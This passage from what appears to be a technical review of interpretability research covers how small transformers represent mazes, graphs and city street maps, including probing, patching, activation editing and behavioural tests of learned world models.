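The baseline for such a score is higher than 50%. A six-by-six maze has 36 cells with four sides each, which makes 144 probes. The 24 sides on the outer edge are always walls. If the maze has no loops and every cell is reachable, it has 35 connections, each of which opens a side of two cells, so 70 of the other 120 sides are open. A set of probes that always answered "wall" on the edge and "open" elsewhere would be right about 65% of the time. Accuracies above 90% are still well above this baseline, but averages that include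 the outer walls overstate the margin.

Some of the evidence suggested that the solver used its map. During training, the probes improved most sharply at about the times when the solver's own performance did, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues called "suggestive but incomplete" evidence of a causal role. Their smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, never developed a clear linear map. In a wider sweep, however, some transformers solved mazes well although the probes found no such map, so good performance does not require a linearly readable one. (Those models may have stored the maze in a form that linear probes miss.)

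The direct test was to edit the map. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to do this along directions found by linear probes failed, and they offer an explanation from two new models, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. Both have six layers and about 19 million parameters, but they represent token order differently. Stan adds a learned vector for each position in the prompt, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys so that attention depends on how far apart two tokens are.

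The prompt lists the connections of the maze one after another, with a semicolon after each:

```
(1,2) <--> (1,3) ; (4,4) <--> (4,5) ; ...
```

In both models, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells to the semicolon that follows them. In Stan, one head mostly attends to the cells that would be dark if the maze were coloured like a chessboard, and another to the cells that would be light. Every connection joins a dark cell to a light one, so together the two heads copy information about both cells.

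In the sparse autoencoder that Spies and colleagues trained on Terry, one feature stood for each connection. Stan used a two-part code, in which a generic feature for semicolons combines with a feature for the particular connection. Roughly, Stan's vector at a semicolon contains

$$a\,\mathbf{s} + b\,\mathbf{e}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the generic direction and $\mathbf{e}$ belongs to the connection. A linear probe can predict the connection with a direction that mixes $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{e}$. But adding that direction to the activations changes $a$ as well as $b$, and so disturbs the part of the code that all connections share.

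This explanation is plausible, but Spies and colleagues inferred it from Stan and did not test it by repairing the failed edits in the earlier models. The place of the edit may also matter. Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed the token that opens the path, whereas Stan and Terry assemble their connections at the semicolons, where later layers can read them again. When Li and colleagues edited the board state in a transformer trained on the board game Othello, changing it at the last token in one layer had some effect, but changing it across several layers worked better, probably because later layers otherwise bring back unedited information from earlier tokens. The open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B also has maps that are readable but hard to edit.

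### Switching connections on and off

To test whether Stan and Terry use their connection features, Spies and colleagues altered the features one at a time and checked whether the model's route fit the altered maze. To add a connection, they raised its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because the missing connection had no semicolon of its own in the prompt. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 examples per connection and scored only those the model had solved before the edit. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without altering a feature did not change the models' behaviour, so the autoencoder itself did not cause the changes in route.

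In Stan, adding connections worked in 35% of cases, while every removal failed. Spies and colleagues found that switching features on generally worked better than switching them off, and suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent.

Stan's failed removals are poor evidence for that asymmetry. To test a removal, the researchers added a connection to the maze for the edit to take away. This made the prompt longer than any in Stan's training, and Stan could not handle it even before the edit. The comparison therefore depends on Terry, where the two edits differ in more than direction. An addition writes a feature at every semicolon, but a removal effectively changes only one, because the feature is almost always zero at the others. The deleted connection also remains in the prompt, where other heads could still read it.

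Because of its limit on prompt length, Stan failed when the extra connection was in the prompt. It could sometimes use the connection when the researchers added it as a feature, which gave Stan more active connections than it had in training without adding any tokens. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's later computation generalises further than its position vectors allow.

These edits show that the connection features influence the route, which the probes alone had not established. The map is therefore at least partly causal by Li and colleagues' definition. The 35% result does not show how much of Stan's behaviour depends on the map.

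### Removing information

Another way to test whether a model uses a variable is to delete it and see whether performance drops. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced activations.

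As a control, they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for words that BERT could see, which it normally predicted with about 94% accuracy:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
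| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% achievable by guessing, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deleting the property. When BERT had to predict hidden words, however, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, so the effect depends somewhat on the task.

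The first row shows the weakness of the method. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to erase grammatical relations, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. The drop to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence about grammatical relations in particular.

Correlated variables can also mislead this procedure. If a navigation model's activations contain only the next move, a classifier can still predict the goal direction from them, and the procedure will delete the next move. The model will then fail even though it never used the goal direction. Elazar and colleagues checked for such side effects by giving BERT the deleted property back as an extra input and retraining its later layers. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% with detailed parts of speech restored, but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.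 The procedure can also make a property seem unused when the model does use it, because it removes only what linear classifiers can find and the model might go on using a nonlinear copy.

### A patch that works through the wrong pathway

Patching avoids large deletions by changing a variable along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not normally use that direction. Patching from a run with activations $\mathbf{h}'$ into a run with activations $\mathbf{h}$, along a unit vector $\mathbf{v}$, gives

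$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + \big((\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{v}\big)\mathbf{v}$$

One example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. An input $x$ produces the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and the output adds twice the second unit to the third, which gives $2 \times 0 + x = x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

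Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit. The hidden vector changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so the patch works perfectly. But the difference along this direction came from the first unit, and the patch activated the second, which is inactive in every normal run.

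Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on sentences that the model must complete by naming which of two people received an object. Patching one optimised direction inside an MLP layer closed 46.7% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names, but patching the entire layer did not close the gap at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They recommend this comparison as a test for the illusion.

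Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects directions that are clearly correct. In the three-unit network, patching the third unit correctly gives an output of 5. After removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, they calculate an output of only 1.8. However, their calculation does not rescale the shortened vector to unit length, as the patching formula requires. Rescaling restores the output of 5, but the misleading direction then passes the test too, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in this small example, since rotating the hidden units can exchange the roles of the two directions.

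The argument about GPT-2 concerns what counts as success. Wu and colleagues point out that the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently closes half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

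The dispute matters less for edits to the residual stream, such as the edits to the maze features. In GPT-2's MLP layers, at least three-quarters of the dimensions cannot affect the layer's output, which leaves plenty of room for misleading directions. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that changed the answer in 74.8% of cases, and it still did so in 63.1% after they removed its disconnected part.

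### Edits outside the normal range

No real input could produce the vector $(3,2,1)$ in the three-unit network, and many other edits also create vectors that no real input could produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, swapping single coordinates between activations will eventually create such vectors. Suppose normal activations have two coordinates and lie within a circle of radius 1. Both $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ are normal, but replacing the second coordinate of the first vector with that of the second gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, which has length 1.27 and lies outside the circle. The paper also reports that several kinds of intervention used in practice produce activations that diverge from normal ones.

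The maze additions are probably a case of this. In a normal run, a connection's feature is active almost only at the semicolon after that connection, but the edit activates it at every semicolon. If the model then produces a new route, that shows later layers can respond to the feature, but they may respond differently when it is active at only one semicolon.

Researchers have begun to build automatic checks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, measures how far a patched activation $\mathbf{a}$ lies from the average of normal ones, adjusted for how much they usually vary:

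$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol\mu)}$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the normal activations. The library flags any patch with $D > 2$, and treats it as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The threshold on $D$ would need to grow with the number of dimensions. In 128 dimensions, a typical sample from a Gaussian distribution has a $D$ of about 11, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all samples.

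Distance also cannot show whether an unusual activation produced the right output through the wrong mechanism. To address this, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds a set of interventions with known harmful cases and scores detectors against it. It also describes a method by Luo and colleagues that moves a steered activation back towards the normal range before the model continues. For a navigation model, a simpler precaution is to patch in the whole residual stream from a real run with a different goal, so that each patched vector has occurred naturally. This is less precise because the patch changes every variable that differs between the two runs.

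## A nearest-to-goal rule in a small transformer

A model's internal procedure is easiest to check when the model is small enough to write out as a formula. Khona and colleagues reduced a navigation transformer to a single attention layer, derived their nearest-to-goal rule from it, and compared the rule's routes with the model's. How far such a rule can reach depends on what the model has stored about its graph, and later studies disagree about what models store.

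### The graphs and the task

The graphs are directed and acyclic, so links run one way and no path returns to a node it has already visited. A wrong turn can therefore be irreversible. Khona and colleagues generated two kinds of graph, each with 200 nodes. In a Bernoulli graph, the nodes have a fixed order, and each possible link from an earlier node to a later one exists with probability 0.05, which gives about 1,000 links. In a hierarchical graph, the nodes form ten layers of 20, and links run only from one layer to the next.

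Khona and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to determine whether a path exists between two nodes, and compared stepwise answers with direct ones. In the stepwise version, each training sequence gave the goal, the start, the nodes in between and a final token for "path" or "no path". The direct version left out the nodes in between. The training data covered 20% of the connected pairs and an equal number of unconnected ones. The test used pairs absent from training.

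The stepwise advantage was larger on hierarchical graphs, where nodes are farther apart, than on Bernoulli graphs. It persisted when the researchers replaced up to 20% of the tokens with random ones, but shrank as they added links to a hierarchical graph, probably because a denser graph has shorter routes and so the model needs to join fewer fragments.

The stepwise models also learned to make steps along nonexistent links only rarely before they began to reach their goals, from about the 200th training step. A model needs only the current node to learn which links it can follow, but it also needs the goal to choose among them.

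### One attention layer and two vectors

For the mechanistic analysis, Khona and colleagues used a model with one attention head and no MLP. When it chose the next node, the head attended mostly to two tokens, the goal $g$ and the current node $c$. Let $\mathbf{e}_x$ be the embedding of node $x$, and $\mathbf{v}_x$ the value vector that the head computes from it. The model uses the same embeddings to read tokens and to score outputs. Ignoring normalisation and position vectors, the score of a candidate $x$ is therefore roughly

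$$\mathbf{e}_x \cdot (\mathbf{e}_c + a_g\mathbf{v}_g + a_c\mathbf{v}_c)$$

where $a_g$ and $a_c$ are the attention weights. The extracted rule drops $\mathbf{e}_c$ and weights the two value vectors equally:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbf{e}_x \cdot (\mathbf{v}_g + \mathbf{v}_c) = \arg\max_x \; (\mathbf{e}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_c + \mathbf{e}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_g)$$

The first product is the current-node term and the second is the goal term. The maximum runs over every node in the graph, not only over the neighbours of $c$, so the current-node term has to stop distant nodes from winning. Some invented scores show how this works:

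| Candidate | Link from the current node? | Current-node term | Goal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| C | Yes | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| D | No | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

D is nearest the goal, but B scores highest because the current node has no link to D. A different goal would change only the goal terms, and C might then score highest.

The current-node term lowers the scores of illegal moves but does not rule them out. If the goal term for D rose above 3.9, the rule would make the illegal jump to D. Sampling can also produce illegal moves. Softmax turns the three totals into probabilities of 61%, 33% and 6%, the last of which is for D. At a sampling temperature of 2, which halves every score before the softmax, the probability of D rises to 15%. Khona and colleagues prompted a trained model 3,000 times with the same start and goal. Higher temperatures gave more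 varied routes but also more invalid ones, and the number of distinct valid routes peaked at an intermediate temperature.

They had expected a sum of this form from Bayes' rule, which splits the log-probability of the next node into three parts:

$$\log P(x \mid c, g) = \log P(x \mid c) + \log P(g \mid x, c) - \log P(g \mid c)$$

The first part depends on which links leave $c$. The second is higher for nodes that are more likely to lead to $g$, and the third is the same for every candidate. If the probability in the second part falls exponentially with the distance from $x$ to $g$, its logarithm falls linearly with that distance, so the best choice is the neighbour nearest the goal. Khona and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument that guided their analysis, not as a proof that training must produce the rule.

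### How closely the rule matches the model

On 500 held-out pairs, the rule reached 99.8% accuracy and the full model 99.6%, a difference of one pair. Two different procedures could both be nearly perfect, so comparing their routes is a stricter test. On 2,000 held-out pairs, more than 75% of the rule's routes matched the model's exactly. Most of the others were probably valid alternatives, since both procedures nearly always succeed. The parts of the computation that the rule omits may still affect which valid route the model takes.

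The evidence is more direct for the goal term than for the current-node term. Khona and colleagues plotted $\mathbf{e}_x\cdot\mathbf{v}_g$ against the distance from $x$ to $g$, measured as the average length of all routes between the two nodes. The product fell as the distance grew, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.106.

The claim that the current-node term encodes links is largely an inference. Khona and colleagues remark that the inner products are highest for neighbours of the current node, but they do not report a comparison with the graph's actual links. The inference is still strong. A rule with only an accurate distance term would jump straight to the goal, since no other node is nearer to it. The extracted rule almost always produces legal routes, so the current-node term must be preventing it from choosing nodes that are not linked to the current one.

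The slope of the goal term is weaker evidence of a detailed distance map than it may appear, because a model that had learned only the fixed order of the nodes could show a similar slope. In a Bernoulli graph, the average route gets about one step longer for every 21 nodes between its ends in this order. But order alone could not produce 99.8% accuracy. A model that always jumped as close to the goal as possible in this order would often land just short of it, at a node with no path to it. The goal term must therefore also carry some information about which nodes can reach the goal.

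Khona and colleagues also found that two-layer models preferred short routes, on average shorter than the true routes between the same nodes. The distance reading explains this, because a neighbour nearer the goal gets a higher score. Copying the training frequencies would not obviously have the same effect. If four nodes are in order and each links to every later one, two of the four routes from the first node to the last begin with the smallest possible step, because the second node offers the most ways to continue. If the training routes are an even sample of all routes, a predictor that matches their frequencies will therefore favour small steps. However, the training data included every link as a one-step route, which may have taught the models to go straight to the goal whenever a link allowed it.

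### Chains of small graphs

The extracted rule depends only on the goal and the current node, so it cannot explain how a model uses a link that appears only in its prompt. Khona and colleagues studied that ability using ten small Bernoulli graphs. For each prompt, they joined several of the graphs into a chain, with one new link between each graph and the next. The prompt contained an example route across each new link, followed by a start node in the first graph and a goal node in the last. They held back 10 of the 45 possible graph pairs for testing.

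A route counted as a success only if it ended at the goal and used every new link. The model succeeded on new orders of graphs only with up to four graphs between the first and the last, the maximum in training. When a prompt described two chains with the same ends but different middles, the model was much more likely to take the chain that came first.

The small graphs were the same in training and testing, so the model could store their links in its weights, but it had to take the order of the graphs from the prompt. Attention maps suggested that it treated the nodes at the new links as intermediate goals, which would let it apply something like the nearest-to-goal rule one graph at a time. Khona and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary.

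### A rule or a compressed memory?

The one-layer model applies the same formula to every pair of nodes, so the formula is a rule in the ordinary sense. But the formula's vectors all belong to the nodes of one graph, and nothing in the prompt could update them if a link closed.

When Khona and colleagues varied the length of the embeddings from 4 to 64 numbers, about 20 were enough for the model to handle all held-out pairs. For 200 nodes, that is about 4,000 numbers plus the attention matrices, whereas a table of next moves would need an entry for each connected pair, up to 19,900 in all.

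How far the rule generalises depends on what these numbers represent. If they reflect how close nodes are in the graph, the model may handle pairs of nodes that no training route connected. If they record only which nodes appeared on routes to each goal, the model should fail when it has to combine the records for several goals.

### Known links and known destinations

In *ALPINE*, Wang and colleagues analysed a similar sum of two terms, whose stored numbers reflect only the links and routes seen in training. This limit comes from training rather than the architecture. They proved that a one-layer transformer can pick at random among the current node's neighbours that can reach the goal, if its embedding size is roughly the number of nodes in the graph.

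Suppose the graph contains the line A→B→C→D→E, and the training data contain each link separately plus the routes A B C and C D E. The model must go from A to E. In training, the next node on the way to E was always D or E, so the goal term is high for those two. The current-node term at A is high for B, so no node scores well on both terms. If A also had a link to a dead-end node X, nothing in the training data would teach the model to prefer B to X.

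Wang and colleagues looked for both terms in trained one-layer transformers. Nearly all the attention went to the goal token, as their theory assumed. In a model trained on a 100-node graph, the large entries in the matrix for the current node matched the real links. The evidence for Khona and colleagues' rule lacks this comparison, which Wang and colleagues made on a different model. When one node could reach another but no training route showed it, the average goal weight was almost the same as for pairs with no path.

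Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the cost on random 100-node graphs. They trained one-layer models on every link and on routes between 10% of the connected pairs. They then grouped the test pairs by how many links separate the start from the nearest node that appears on a training route to the same goal, not counting the first node of that route:

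| Links from the start to the nearest such node | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% |
| 2 | 63.8% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% |

In the example above, D is the nearest such node for a journey to E, so a journey that starts at A belongs in the last row. The weakness is hard to see in the overall accuracy of 89.3% because most test pairs needed little joining.

Zhong and colleagues improved results by training models to predict the node two or three steps ahead as well as the next one. Their best version reached 45.4% on the hardest group. If $k$ leads to $m$, and $m$ appears on routes to the goal, an error in predicting $m$ two steps ahead can raise the goal weight for $k$ and so combine the two facts. The same mechanism adds small positive weights for links that do not exist. In a simplified model, these averaged 0.16, compared with 1.90 for real links.

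A theoretical result in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why unseen pairs of current node and goal are difficult. Suppose a model could learn any function of the current node and the goal. Its loss would be lowest when its predictions for each training pair matched how often each next node followed that pair, but its predictions for unseen pairs would not affect the loss. Any success on unseen pairs must therefore come from parameters that the model shares between pairs. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates routes and training reinforces the correct ones, can find routes that were missing from the original data.

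The high accuracy of Khona and colleagues' model does not contradict these results. The training data for their main two-layer experiments included every route between 20% of the connected pairs. If the one-layer model was trained on similar data, few held-out pairs would have required a long join. Noroozizadeh and colleagues similarly point out that the training routes overlapped with the test routes, varied in length and supplied every intermediate node, all of which make the task easier to learn.

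### When memorised links form a map

To remove those aids, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used their graph of equal-length arms around a central node. The model receives the tip of an arm and must choose the first node on the path from the centre to that tip. The rest of the route is easy after that, because there is only one way to continue.

In the strictest version, the training data contained every link separately and the correct first node for 75% of the arms, but no complete routes. On the remaining arms, transformers chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. A random guess among $d$ arms would be right $1/d$ of the time.

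Noroozizadeh and colleagues call a stored list of links associative memory. In its simplest form, each node $u$ has an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, nearly perpendicular to the others, and a separate matrix $W$ stores the links:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$$

This score is high only if $u$ and $v$ are neighbours. Getting from the tip to the first node would take a chain of up to ten lookups. Such a chain is hard to learn because almost every wrong combination of lookups gives an equally bad answer, so training provides little signal about how to improve.

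In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the structure of the graph:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

Suppose four nodes form a line, A–B–C–D, and training gives them vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 40°, 80° and 120°. The dot product of A with B is 0.77, with C 0.17, and with D −0.5. It falls with distance even though A has no direct link to C or D. In the large graphs, the tip and the first node of an arm had more similar embeddings than nodes from different arms. The model could therefore replace a chain of lookups with one comparison.

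The global structure also appeared in models trained only on separate links, so it did not depend on training for navigation. Those models could then learn the navigation task from a sample of arms. A lack of capacity did not force the models to adopt the structure, because the same architectures could still memorise the links as a list when the researchers froze the embeddings of small models at random values. On a tiny graph, models could reach the list form in two training steps but needed about 100 to reach the geometric form.

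Noroozizadeh and colleagues find part of the explanation in a simpler two-layer network, whose embeddings come to follow a few leading eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. These eigenvectors vary gradually from node to node, so they describe the graph's overall shape. Similar vectors appear in a proposed account of how transformers navigate graphs given in the prompt. It is still unknown why larger models learn the geometric form instead of an easier list. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) develops a theory of geometric storage for facts in general, in which a subject's embedding combines the vectors of its attributes and an MLP selects the attribute requested in the prompt.

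These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *ALPINE*. No training route connected the first node of a test arm to its tip, yet the models learned that the two belonged together. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The theory in *ALPINE* gives each pair of nodes an independent weight, whereas learned embeddings share numbers across pairs. The trained transformers in *ALPINE* did have learned embeddings, but their graphs were much denser and contained only forward links. On the large graphs with arms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train their models on every link in both directions. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

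### Memorised neighbours and false shortcuts

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* that larger transformers, with five layers, also memorise which nodes are neighbours. Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLP layers with sparse approximations, similar to sparse autoencoders, and tracks which of their features contribute to an output. On prompts that listed part of a larger graph, the traces showed that the model combined relevant links. For example, on the route from node 4 through node 5 to node 7, it merged information about the links 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicted node 5.

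The researchers then gave a trained model a single node name, with no goal and no list of links. The model consistently predicted real neighbours of that node as the next token. In a model with 192 numbers per vector, the embedding layer alone captured all the neighbours, while a model with 96 spread this information more evenly across its layers. This supports the idea of a current-node term independent of the goal. The experiment did not test whether the models also stored distances.

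The stored links could also override the prompt. During training on parts of a ten-node graph, the models first learned to navigate the whole graph, and only later learned to use only the links the prompt listed.

A model that stores how close nodes are to each other can produce links that don't exist in the graph. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on routes through graphs of 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with many links inside them and fewer between them. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as training continued, from 97% to 85% with 50 communities and from 100% to 98% with 10. In the graph whose errors they analysed in detail, the most common mistake was a jump to a node three links away, and such jumps made up a growing share of the errors.

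They hypothesise that a node which often appears a few steps after the current one gradually gets a higher score, as if it were a neighbour. In the invented example with B, C and D, suppose further training raised the current-node term for D from −1.0 to 1.5. Its total would become 3.0, just above the 2.9 for B, and the model would move to D even though the current node has no link to it. Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Fine-tuning with a reward for using real links raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, compared with about 20 for further training on correct routes.

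## Testing for a learned street map by behaviour alone

A model that moves along a link missing from the graph may have stored a false link, or it may have stored the right map but tracked its position on it incorrectly. Vafa and colleagues tried to infer what their taxi models had learned about Manhattan mainly from the models' moves and the probabilities they assigned. The models almost never proposed an illegal turn on ordinary routes, but their behaviour was inconsistent from one situation to another. The researchers concluded that the models' maps of the city were incoherent. The evidence of inconsistency is strong, but the conclusion about the maps also depends on an assumption that outputs alone cannot support.

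### Three sets of training routes

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets from the Manhattan street graph, which has at most one street leaving an intersection in each compass direction. They trained transformers from scratch on each set:

| Training set | How they built the routes | Routes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route for each recorded taxi ride | 2.9 million | 89.3 million |
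| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after adding random delays to the streets, with 50 sets of delays | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random start, with the destination wherever the walk ends | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

All three models produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new origin-destination pairs. The routes from the shortest-paths model were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

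### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

A common test of a learned world model checks whether the most probable next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues show the test's weakness with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a predictor that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 still makes a legal prediction in more than 99% of positions.

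They also prove that a model has recovered all the rules if, after every possible sequence, its possible next tokens are exactly the legal ones. But a model can come very close to this standard while missing most of the structure, because two different boards often allow the same next several moves. In one of their examples, the shortest sequence that is legal on one board but not on the other has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both.

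A test of one move also can't distinguish two street corners that both have exits to the north and east, even if they are miles apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some longer continuation is valid from one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations.

### Compression and distinction

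In their tests, a state is a pair consisting of the current intersection and the destination. The model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold $\varepsilon$, normally 0.01. A small map with two-way streets shows how the tests work:

```
(0,1) --- (1,1) --- (2,1)
  |         |
(0,0) --- (1,0)
```

Suppose the destination is (2,1). From (0,0), the routes `east north` and `north east` both end at (1,1), so they lead to the same state, and the same continuations are legal after both. Suppose a model gives `west` a probability of 5% after the first route and 0.5% after the second. It then accepts continuations that begin with `west` only after the first route, which is a compression error. Its most probable move could still be `east` after both routes, so the next-move test would miss the error.

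To measure compression, the researchers pick a random state and two routes of equal length that lead to it. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one route and check whether the model accepts all of them after the other. The pair scores 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many states.

The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. Let $D_W$ be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second, and $D_m$ the set that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. Let $B_W$ and $B_m$ keep only the minimal members of each set, meaning those that do not begin with a shorter member. Then

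$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

On the small map, suppose the first state is (1,1) and the second is (0,1), both with the destination (2,1). Up to a length of two tokens, $B_W$ contains `west`, `south west` and `east stop`, the last because stopping is legal only at the destination. If the model separates the two states only by `west` and `north`, its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1/2, because no street leads north from (1,1).

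### High legality, low consistency

The table compares the older tests with the new ones. The probe is linear and reads the current intersection from the last layer.

| Training routes | Legal next move | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
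| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The variety of the routes probably helps explain the random-walk model's lead. Model size does not, because the noisy-paths model is just as large. The board game Othello showed a similar contrast, where a transformer trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The score of 0.98 also shows that a transformer can pass the test.

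The low distinction recall of the two shortest-path models is weaker evidence against a learned street map than it looks. The test checks for legal moves, but these models learned which moves lie on a good route. An ideal shortest-path predictor at (1,1) on the small map would accept only `east stop`. It would reject `west` even if its map included that street, so its recall would be 1/3. Compression is a fairer test of such a model, because a predictor that tracked its corner and destination should continue the same way after either route to that corner. But the routes in the test come from random walks, which can look very different from the shortest paths in training.

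Compression is also a strict measure. The random-walk model scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues checked only single next tokens, but 0.50 when they checked complete continuations. Testing 30 continuations of 50 moves each requires the model to pass 1,500 checks. If it failed each check independently with a probability of one in 2,000, it would pass them all only 47% of the time. A model can therefore score 0.50 even if it rarely fails any single check. Beckmann and colleagues later kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The random-walk model's compression score was 0.98 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away.

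The threshold affects the scores too. In a smaller set of trials with the random-walk model, compression was 0.16 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.46 at 0.01 and 0.79 at 0.0001. At 0.000001 it reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model now accepted too many continuations. Vafa and colleagues take this trade-off as a sign that no threshold lets the model do well on all the metrics. However, at 0.0001 its distinction precision was 1.00 and its recall 0.97, so the model looks much better at that setting than in the main results.

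In later training runs, the random-walk result was easier to improve than the shortest-paths result. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, retrained a model on the shortest paths and obtained nearly the same scores, including 0.108 for compression. Training it to predict several tokens ahead, with extra terms to keep its internal predictions realistic, raised compression only to 0.143. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance had not levelled off after one pass through the random-walk data. After six passes, ordinary next-token training gave a compression score of 0.65, and training the model to predict its own next internal state as well gave 0.71.

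### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency matters in use. While a model generated a route, they overrode its move with a fixed probability at each step. A random detour substitutes a randomly chosen legal move, and an adversarial detour substitutes the legal move the model ranks lowest. They allowed a detour only if the model could still reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the fraction of routes that were legal throughout and ended at the destination:

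| Training routes | No detours | 1% random | 10% random | 50% random | 75% random | 75% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

A single detour probably made the shortest-paths model fail on most routes. Its training routes average about 38 moves. At a detour rate of 1%, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour, and the model succeeded on 69%. Zhong and colleagues measured the same success rate in a version of the test where every forced turn differed from the model's own choice.

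The models that did worse on compression and distinction also handled detours worse, which Vafa and colleagues take as support for their metrics. Familiarity could explain some of this pattern, because a forced wrong turn produces a history that no shortest-path training route contains, whereas random walks contain many pointless turns. The random-walk model still had trouble when most of its moves were forced, but longer training helped here too. In Teoh and colleagues' six-pass runs, 85% of routes were valid at a 75% rate of random detours, and 95% were valid when the model was also trained to predict internal states.

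### Drawing the map from the routes

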